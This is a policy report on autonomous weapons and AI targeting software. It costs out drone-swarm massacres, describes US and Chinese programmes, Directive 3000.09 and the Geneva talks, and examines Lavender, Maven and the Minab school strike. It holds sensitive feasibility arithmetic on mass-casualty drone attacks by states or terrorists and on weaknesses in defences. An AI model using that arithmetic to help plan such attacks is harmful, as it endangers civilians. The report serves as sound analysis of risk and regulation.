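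Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, as saying that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-protected target inside Russia, around ten reach it, and these often do negligible damage. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives, at least a hundred times as much as at the front. A long-range drone carries a bigger warhead than an FPV drone and might kill several people, but it is unlikely to average a hundred.

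Aguirre doubles the estimate to account for delivery, which may be fair for a town next to the front but is much too low for a defended city hundreds of kilometres away. The higher allowance would not apply to a ruler attacking people at home, because the drones would not have to cross a border or enemy air defences.

But long-range attacks are growing quickly. Russia launched more than 100,000 drones at Ukraine in 2025, compared with about 15,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). Delivery could become easier, as production did, but a state that can build 4 million small drones still can't get most of them to a distant city.

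### Deadlier weapons that states already own

Maas and colleagues' last objection also holds for any state with nuclear weapons. They cite estimates that a North Korean warhead costs between $18 million and $53 million, and that an American B61 bomb costs $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft. A single nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people. Killing 100,000 with drones would cost $400 million even under the cheaper of the Ukrainian assumptions, roughly eight to twenty times the price of the North Korean warhead.

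That comparison leaves out the cost of becoming a nuclear power. A state without nuclear weapons would first have to pay for reactors or enrichment plants and obtain materials that other governments watch closely. Maas and colleagues accept that swarms might appeal to such a state because their parts are easier to get. For a state that already has warheads, a swarm would at most supplement its arsenal.

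Maas and colleagues quote a 1969 UN study that compared the cost of inflicting one civilian casualty per square kilometre using different weapons, including chemical and biological ones.

| Type of weapon | Cost in 1969 dollars |
|---|---|
| Conventional | $2,000 |
| Nuclear | $800 |
| Chemical | $600 |
| Biological | $1 |

Aguirre's $400 isn't directly comparable with the UN's chemical and biological figures, although it falls between them, because it is the price of one death and they refer to casualties spread over an area. The UN figures are also 57 years old. Since then, US prices have risen about ninefold, and guided weapons have made conventional attacks far more accurate. Maas and colleagues consider the UN figures badly outdated, and they can't be used as current prices.

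The cost gap between conventional and biological weapons is more informative than any single number. Drones with explosives are conventional weapons, and if better guidance had made conventional attacks a hundred times cheaper and nothing else had changed, they would still cost twenty times as much as biological ones. But the UN figures are for weapons that a state had already developed and could spread effectively, and developing and spreading them is the hard part for anyone else. Using Aguirre's figure of $100 per drone, Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". At Ukrainian drone prices, the disadvantage is considerably larger.

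### Rogue states and the threat to cities

Choussat offers the strongest recent reply to such doubts. Armies still depend on pilots because choosing targets at the front is difficult, but that difficulty matters little to an attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately. Software too crude for an army could therefore be good enough for a massacre. Choussat thinks that most of the technology already exists, and that ethics and the lack of a military reason for such weapons hold them back more than engineering does.

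He is right that the task is easier, but drones cannot yet do it reliably. The Russian drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia probably missed its target. An attacker indifferent to accuracy might accept many such misses, but each one raises the number of drones needed per death.

Choussat also disagrees with Kallenborn about deterrence. He expects the United States and China to build fully autonomous drones first, but thinks they would gain little because both have nuclear weapons. A rogue state without nuclear weapons would gain much more from being able to threaten a rival's cities. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city, and a pathogen could infect the attacker's own people, while drones would stay in the city they attacked. Drone parts come from ordinary consumer electronics, so export controls are unlikely to stop a determined government from getting them. Russia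 or China might also supply finished designs to allies.

Which of the two is right probably depends on the country under threat. A nuclear power with layered air defences would have good reason to doubt that a swarm could get through, and could retaliate with far more destructive weapons. A poorer neighbour with few defences might take the threat seriously, even if the attacker couldn't kill a million people. By the same arithmetic, a force able to kill 100,000 would cost between $400 million and $2 billion at Ukrainian prices, without the added cost of long-range delivery. Choussat's argument therefore gives more reason to expect attacks that kill thousands than attacks that kill a million.

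He adds that terrorists might also buy or build large numbers of drones. Maas and colleagues think a mass-casualty attack by terrorists is possible, but doubt that any terrorist group could expand it to a global scale or prepare it unnoticed.

### Defences, range and batteries

Because jamming does little against autonomous drones, defenders have to destroy or block them physically. Kallenborn listed lasers, machine guns, high-powered microwaves, interceptor drones and nets, and noted in 2020 that several were still in development or not widely used.

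Defenders do best by stopping a drone attack on its way to a city, because interceptors are much cheaper than long-range drones but can cost more than small ones. Powers reports that a Ukrainian charity, the Prytula Foundation, funds interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each and can bring down Russia's long-range Geran drones. If a long-range drone costs $20,000 or more, the defender can miss several times and still spend less than the attacker. Against a $500 FPV drone, the interceptor costs up to four times as much as its target. A larger aircraft carrying small drones to the city would be an obvious target, as Kallenborn says of the motherships that might support a swarm.

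Choussat doubts that any defence could protect a whole city. Small drones are hard to pick out on radar, buildings block the defenders' line of sight, and microwave weapons work poorly through walls. Nets and other barriers must be in place before an attack, so the attacker can study them. These are good reasons to think that some drones would always get through, but they don't show that millions would, or that each would find a victim. Paul Scharre suggested a simple defence soon after the film *Slaughterbots* appeared, remarking that chicken wire could stop its tiny drones.

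Battery life also limits an attack. Choussat puts the flight time of a 30-gram reconnaissance drone at about half an hour, twice that of an armed FPV drone. Smaller drones are cheaper and easier to transport, but Maas and colleagues doubt the tiniest could do much more than reconnaissance, because their power, range and payload are limited. Rain, snow and wind also ground small drones or shorten their flights. Choussat believes attackers could make the batteries last considerably longer, and better batteries would also help them.

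Multiplying up from one death to a million is also unreliable because each wave of drones would probably kill fewer people per drone than the one before. The first wave over an unsuspecting city would reach people in the street. Within minutes, many survivors would be indoors, and within days the authorities would have put up nets and brought in interceptors. The totals in the table assume a constant rate, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what an attack on cities would require.

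### No such attack so far

Nine years after the film, nobody is known to have used an autonomous swarm to kill even a thousand people. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a reply to Aguirre, had already cited the passage of three years as evidence against claims that the weapon was cheap and feasible. Kallenborn found no use of a true swarm in combat by 2020. The nearest case was an attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 with 13 crude drones, all of which Russia said it had stopped. According to Maas and colleagues, Israel used a swarm over Gaza in May 2021 to find and strike targets, but on nothing like the scale of a mass killing.

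The fact that no state has yet carried out a massacre with a drone swarm is, by itself, weak evidence of safety. No state has dropped a nuclear bomb on a city since 1945 either, though several could. Russia's behaviour is more informative. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV drones have hit civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". Russia has forces willing to kill civilians with drones and factories that make millions of drones, yet it has relied mainly on pilots attacking one target at a time. The most likely explanations are that its software and means of delivery are not good enough, or that a massacre by swarm would bring too little military benefit.

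A long war between two industrial states could also kill a million people with drones, but it would take years, and pilots would pick most of the targets. The ministry counted about 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones between January and mid-July 2026, in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). That is roughly 30,000 a month, on top of the 240,000 in 2025. At that pace, the total since the start of 2025 would pass one million early in 2028. Many of those soldiers will have survived their wounds, so deaths would be lower, though the total also leaves out everyone killed by Russian drones.

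## What the United States and China are building, and the rules on it

Russia and Ukraine built their drone forces during a war. The United States and China have much larger economies, and each is building a drone force partly in case it has to fight the other over Taiwan. No treaty specifically forbids either country from letting those drones choose their own targets.

### From Replicator to DAWG

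The American effort began in August 2023 with Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones in under two years. The Pentagon calls such drones "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing them. Defense One (2026) describes the plan as a strategic counter to China. China could bring more ships, missiles and troops than the United States to a war near the Chinese coast, and the Pentagon hoped that large numbers of drones would offset that advantage.

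Replicator soon fell behind. Members of Congress complained of slow progress, and the initiative had neither a permanent home nor steady funding. DroneXL (2026) reports a string of test failures and missed fielding targets. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and passed its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, inside Special Operations Command. (Some officials call it the "Working Group", but it is the same body.)

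DAWG tests drones with the companies that make them, along with "orchestration tools" for coordinating many machines, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) reports remarks by DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, at a conference in September 2026. He said all of DAWG's systems are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of them would select their own targets. He also said special forces at an exercise in Alabama were using six to eight different drone systems, each requiring its own skills, and that he wanted to cut these to one or two. An army that hasn't settled on common controls for its existing drones is probably some years from using them in large, coordinated groups.

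### When the Pentagon announced the new command

Some accounts date the Autonomous Warfare Command to April 2026. They probably confuse it with two earlier announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | The military published notice of a Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command | A regional body within Southern Command, which covers Latin America |
| April 29 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare would come shortly | A body subordinate to one of the existing combatant commands |
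| June 11 | A Senate committee published plans to permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | A proposal in a defence bill |
| September 30 | Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command | A full combatant command under a four-star officer |
| November 30 | A Pentagon memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations | An internal deadline |

The regional command is meant to use drones against drug cartels and in disaster relief, according to Air University's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Six days later, Hegseth promised something more ambitious, but less than he had announced in September. Each of the eleven US combatant commands runs operations in a region or handles a worldwide task such as transport. A sub-unified command works inside one of them, as US Forces Korea does within the Indo-Pacific command. Inside Government Contracts' *The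 Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains the distinction and adds that the Pentagon declined to say whether Hegseth had meant the Southern Command body.

The plan announced on September 30 is to create a twelfth combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command does not exist yet, and creating it takes an act of Congress. Until then, a team named Project Agincourt is preparing for it, and an internal Pentagon memo sets a deadline of January 7, 2027 for the team to send the president a nominee for commander. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). He could presumably set up much of the organisation that way, without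 the legal standing of a combatant command. Each of the armed services will also form its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Hegseth wants the command to both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers can change a design within weeks of seeing it fail. He presented this as the lesson of Ukraine in the speech covered by *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo adds the aim of "winning the cost exchange". Marks had given an example of the United States losing that exchange, in which an enemy can send a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship. Both statements are about unmanned systems in general, and neither commits the command to weapons that pick their own targets.

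The Pentagon has not published a drone count for the command. The Pentagon's separate Drone Dominance Program aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by the end of 2027. Ukraine's factories make 300,000 such drones in about two weeks.

### The money requested and the money granted

DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. This is apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

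Much of the rise comes from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance, which the individual services had previously budgeted for. A better comparison is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026 (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). The request is about four times that amount, although the two categories may not match exactly.

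Congress has not approved most of the request. The ordinary defence budget included $1 billion of it, and the other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. By September, that bill looked increasingly likely to fail, according to Breaking Defense. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the new command's start-up money depends on the same bill.

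In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a much smaller sum. Its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, DAWG would receive about 7 percent of what the administration wanted, but still almost eighteen times its 2026 budget. The bill is not law. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee reasoned that lasting progress needs steady yearly funding and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it.

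### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon much as this report does. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must approve each one before development begins and again before troops receive it, unless it is exempt. Exempt weapons include supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

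The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, because a person can exercise judgement without approving each target. Suppose a commander knows from tests how a drone performs, picks an area with no civilians in it and lets the drone search there for tanks for half an hour. The commander has exercised judgement about the attack, and the Pentagon could reasonably call the level appropriate, even though no person chose which tank to hit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

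In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still treated the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive as the rule in force, and Vincent mentions no change to it when reporting on the new command. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in or end an attack, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. It would bar AI from nuclear launch decisions. Yet the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

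The requirement to allow intervention could be the strictest part. A drone that flies without a radio link, to avoid jamming, can't receive an order to stop. The rule would change little if the Pentagon accepted a timer or a fixed search area as a way to end an attack, but it would exclude the weapons with the most military value if the Pentagon insisted on a live link.

A House amendment would extend Pentagon policy to software that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The House also wants the Pentagon to report AI incidents to Congress, a proposal that the defence analyst Bryan Clark linked to the department's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and Paul Scharre told a conference in June that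 the country needs a law as well as a policy. Their advice is sound because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking anyone outside the executive branch.

### China's swarms and drone carriers

There is much less public evidence about China than about the United States. China has no independent legislature to debate its military budget, and most pictures of its drones come from state media or the manufacturers.

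Tests are the most useful evidence of what China's drones can do. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it released video of a truck firing small attack drones from a block of 48 tubes. State television said in January 2026 that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. China can evidently launch many drones at once and keep them in formation. It is unclear whether they could find and hit targets while an enemy jams them and shoots back, and China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

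China has also built aircraft and ships to carry drones closer to their targets. The Jiu Tian, a large jet-powered drone intended to release smaller ones in flight, first flew in December 2025. According to Chinese reports, it has a range of 7,000 kilometres and can carry six tonnes. If each small drone weighed five kilograms with its packaging, one aircraft could carry 1,200 of them. The aircraft would make it easier to reach a distant city, but delivering four million drones would still take more than 3,000 flights. The Sichuan, an assault ship with a catapult for fixed-wing drones, began sea trials in November 2025. It is better suited to a war over Taiwan than to an attack on a population.

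Outsiders learn less from parades. In Beijing on September 3, 2025, the Chinese army showed unmanned combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Each exists at least as a convincing model, but outsiders don't know how many the army has bought or what their software can do.

Press reports have described a Chinese order for about a million small attack drones by 2026, which the Chinese government has not confirmed. Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones, so China has the industry to fill such an order.

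American estimates mostly concern China's intentions. US intelligence officials have said that President Xi Jinping told the army to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. That date helps explain why Washington is in a hurry, but it is a goal for the whole army and is not evidence of how far its drones can act without human control. Officials who want money for American drones also have a reason to emphasize the date.

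AI is central to Chinese military doctrine. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said it expected war to become "intelligentised", which in Chinese military writing means that AI speeds up everything from reconnaissance to the choice of targets. In Geneva, China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not on their development. Under China's definition, a weapon would count as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, so China could sign such a ban and continue to build almost every weapon described here.

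### Why each side builds faster than it would alone

Fear of falling behind can drive two governments to build weapons that both would rather do without. The table illustrates this with a simple model in which each government either holds back or builds quickly. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to one of the governments.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
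| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

This government does best if neither side builds, an outcome worth 4 to it, and worst if only the rival builds, which is worth 0. Building is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival also builds. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or hold back will build, even though it would prefer that neither did.

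Speed makes the fear worse because software can pick a target and attack within seconds, and a side that waits for human approval might lose its weapons before it fires them. If this risk lowers the value of holding back alone from 0 to −4, holding back is the better choice only when p is above six sevenths, or about 86 percent.

Inspections could in principle give each side that much confidence. They work fairly well for missile silos and warships, which satellites can count. An inspector could establish a drone's range and payload, but a drone that is piloted on the day of the inspection could be made autonomous later by a software update. Neither government would let the other read the code, because an enemy who knew how the software recognises targets could learn to fool it.

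When both countries are building autonomous weapons, each is tempted to cut testing, because a year of trials delays a weapon by a year and the rival may not wait. There are signs of this in Washington. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 budget, told reporters that drones now change "in a timeframe of weeks", according to DefenseScoop. The same budget would cut the Pentagon's operational test office by two thirds, while the Senate bill would give that office the job of checking autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt. Faster development calls for more testing, since every software update can introduce a new fault.

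The model fits the American case only in part. Replicator was aimed at China, but Marks spoke mainly of Ukraine and the Middle East when he explained what worried him. Congressional officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the idea of a separate command was partly inspired by the drone forces that Ukraine set up in 2024 and Russia in 2025. The United States would probably be buying many drones even if China had none. A government also doesn't act as a single player. The Senate committee, for example, offered only a small fraction of the money requested. Still, the rivalry with China makes it harder for anyone in Washington to argue for slowing down, and the American budget, which Chinese officials can read, may have the same effect in China.

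### The case for building them

The United States has argued in Geneva since 2018 that autonomy can protect civilians. A weapon that recognises its target can use a smaller charge, and an army that misses less often needs to fire fewer weapons. Designers can make a drone switch off if it finds no target. Software also doesn't act out of anger or panic. In Kherson, Russian drone pilots chose to chase cyclists, whom a drone that attacked only armoured vehicles would not have targeted.

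This is a good argument about armies that want to spare civilians and test their weapons. It doesn't apply to an army that wants to kill civilians, because that army can change the settings that limit a drone to attacking armoured vehicles. Even for a careful army, the benefit depends on trials, and the race puts pressure on armies to cut those back.

A second argument is that strong forces prevent wars. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones and turn it into an "unmanned hellscape" for an invasion fleet. If China's leaders expected that, they might never invade. For example, if a war over Taiwan would kill a million people and the drones cut its probability from 10 percent to 8 percent, they would save 20,000 lives on average. That could outweigh many deaths from faulty weapons.

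But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and DAWG's systems are secret. Drones that could stop an invasion fleet might also be able to strike ports and airfields first, so a Chinese general could mistake defensive preparations for plans to attack. It is therefore unclear whether autonomous weapons make a war over Taiwan more or less likely, and that effect matters more to the total number of deaths than how many people each drone can kill.

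### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In March 2026 more than 70 states wanted to start negotiating from a draft text. The American delegation objected to the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. That wording would easily fit Directive 3000.09, while "control" might require someone to be able to stop the weapon. In September the experts at the talks agreed on a set of elements for a future agreement but left its legal form open.

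On November 21, 2026, the parties decided to start developing international rules, and experts have two years to draft a text. The parties have not decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (The News International, 2026) describes the outcome as two more years of discussion and reports that human rights groups criticised the lack of immediate action. Both descriptions are fair, since the parties agreed to work on a text without promising to adopt it.

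The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty. Its official Cordula Droege warned after the meeting that without regulation "it will be much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle". The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest so that they behave predictably. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal, but the quadcopters that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Bakhmut would be illegal. The drone that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would be harder to classify. Its software was probably targeting a propane tank, so it would come under the restrictions, and lawyers would have to argue about whether its behaviour was predictable.

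The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work about a year before the experts' term ends. By the end of that term, thousands of autonomous weapons may exist, and their owners will want any new rule to permit them. The states with the most advanced programmes could also refuse to join a treaty. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China might still discourage smaller armies and exporters, but it would do little to limit the largest arsenals.

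### How the ban on biological weapons differs

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country belongs to it, including the United States, Russia and China. No comparable treaty bans autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, so an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians. But a state may build and own as many as it likes.

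| | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Possession by states | Illegal | Legal |
| Routine international inspections | None | None |
| What outsiders can sometimes establish | Whether an attack took place, from patients and samples | Whether a drone had a radio link and onboard targeting software, from its wreckage |
| What they usually can't establish | Whether a laboratory's work is for defence or attack | Whether software or a person chose a given target |

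The ban on biological weapons is far stronger on paper than the rules on autonomous weapons, but states can hardly verify compliance any better. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, and a laboratory that makes vaccines may have much the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Members exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but nobody routinely checks these declarations. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but they need access to the site and can arrive only after people have fallen ill.

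The two regimes differ mainly in what a government can do openly. A state that wants biological weapons must hide the laboratories, keep the staff quiet and train its troops in secret, and it risks sanctions if a defector talks. The Pentagon, by contrast, can ask Congress for $54.6 billion, advertise for suppliers and plan new careers for drone operators. The need for secrecy did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it makes such weapons harder to build and to integrate into an army's plans. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could have some of the same effect, even without inspectors.

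The Biological Weapons Convention gives less protection against a terrorist group or a lone scientist than against a state. It requires governments to outlaw biological weapons on their own territory, but a small group intending mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by another law. Such a group can also work in a much smaller space than an army needs.

Autonomous weapons may at least leave better records. A treaty could copy the Senate bill's requirement to log target selection and require a state accused of an unlawful strike to hand over the log. Investigators would then learn what the software had detected and whether anyone had approved the attack. But the accused state would control the log and could delete or alter it before handing it over.

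## Gaza and Iran: software that proposes targets faster than people can check them

In Gaza and Iran, people approved the strikes and fired the weapons, but software helped draw up the target lists. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons largely exclude such software, yet it has probably contributed to far more deaths than drones that pick their own targets.

### From data to strike

A targeting support system gathers data such as drone video, satellite images, phone records and old intelligence files. It then matches records that seem to concern the same person or place, such as a phone number and a home address, and scores each person or building by how closely it resembles known military targets. Officers review the candidates above a chosen score, estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and approve or reject each one. A crew then carries out the approved attacks.

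A mistake at an early step carries over into the later ones. Suppose a fighter gives his old phone to a cousin. The software still links the phone to the fighter, so it gives the cousin a high score, and a drone follows the phone to the cousin's house. The army attacks the wrong man even though every later step works as designed. If commanders lower the score threshold to get more targets, the share of mistakes usually rises, because the added people resemble known fighters less closely.

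Human approval can catch such errors only if the officer has time and some evidence that didn't come from the same software. An officer who sees only the score and the file behind it can't tell that someone else now has the phone. Approval becomes a formality when officers have a few seconds for each name, or when they are ordered to treat the list as settled. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross as saying that people trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, and that soldiers in a war are usually all three.

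### Lavender and The Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender proposes people to attack. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, "almost automatically" according to The Conversation. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

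These systems greatly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new software produced 100 a day.

According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Lieber Institute reports that it recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. That number depended on the score threshold, so it partly reflects what commanders asked for.

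Officers told +972, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, that early in the war the military gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp". He spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with loose ties to an armed group or none.

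At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, 100 officers working ten hours a day would need a little over five weeks. A large military at war could probably have found 100 officers, though perhaps not 100 trained ones. Somebody decided that a quick check was enough, although the software made that choice tempting.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

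Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree. In both, Lavender gathers and compares data, and a person looks at the result. They differ on how much work that person does. The military's reply concerns what its rules require, while the officers described what happened in practice, so both could be accurate. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but nobody outside the military can check how typical their experience was, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one of them. (Gault writes that the Israeli military itself told journalists it did not vet the lists thoroughly. The admission came from the anonymous officers.)

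*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of how soldiers use AI advice, more directly disputes the story that officers had only seconds to decide. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, it calls that story "likely incorrect" and argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If that is right, the commanders' standards are more to blame than the software's speed, though the checks would be no more thorough.

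Commanders also set how many bystanders a strike could kill. The officers said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a low-ranking Hamas member and as many as 100 for a commander, according to a news report carried by Nordot. These limits could matter far more than Lavender's errors. With a 10 percent error rate, 100 strikes on people marked as low-ranking members would include ten aimed at people marked by mistake, but the limits would have allowed those 100 strikes to kill up to 1,500 or 2,000 bystanders. Actual deaths per strike were presumably lower on average, but bombing people at home puts their families at risk even when the software has identified the right man.

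### Maven in the war on Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, and uses image recognition to find possible targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

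The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and their strikes that day killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

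A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each check could have taken longer than that, because armies prepare target lists long before a war and many teams work at once. But thorough review at this pace takes a large staff. If each target needed two hours of one person's time that day, the work would occupy 250 people on eight-hour shifts. Preparation also helps less as a war goes on, because the army uses up its old list and has to find new targets under pressure.

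Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence on each target. He also warned that one design flaw can do outsized damage because the same software prepares so many recommendations. Unlike an analyst's misreading of a single image, a flaw that makes the software misclassify a certain type of building produces the same error wherever that type appears.

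### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. An early account in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the death toll at 175 or more and attributed the attack to an American "targeting error".

According to O'Connor, press reports citing US officials give three causes: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If the intelligence was outdated, the error existed before any software read the file, and a human analyst could have made the same mistake with it. If someone ignored a warning, a person or a system had noticed the problem in time, and the chain of command failed to act on it. Only over-reliance concerns how people used the AI, and the reports don't establish which recommendation they trusted too much.

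Outdated records led to mistaken strikes long before Maven. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building. Nobody caught the mistake because the databases used to check targets still listed the embassy at its old address.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true, but it means less while the main evidence remains secret. Software can also work as intended and still give a hurried officer an old file.

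Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time of the Minab strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it a financial and legal interest in the matter. But his claim is plausible, because a company that supplies a model for classified work may never see how officers use it. The people who know Claude's weaknesses best may therefore not learn how it performed.

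The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but had released no results by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had also put off a separate review of the intelligence. In September the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

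A UN fact-finding mission investigated without access to American records. It said in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States was behind the strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than criminal courts apply. Identifying who fired the missile also doesn't explain why officers chose the building.

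Some commentators drew lessons from Minab within weeks. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The danger is real, but the developer is unlikely to know what happened inside an American targeting cell.

### Experiments on automation bias

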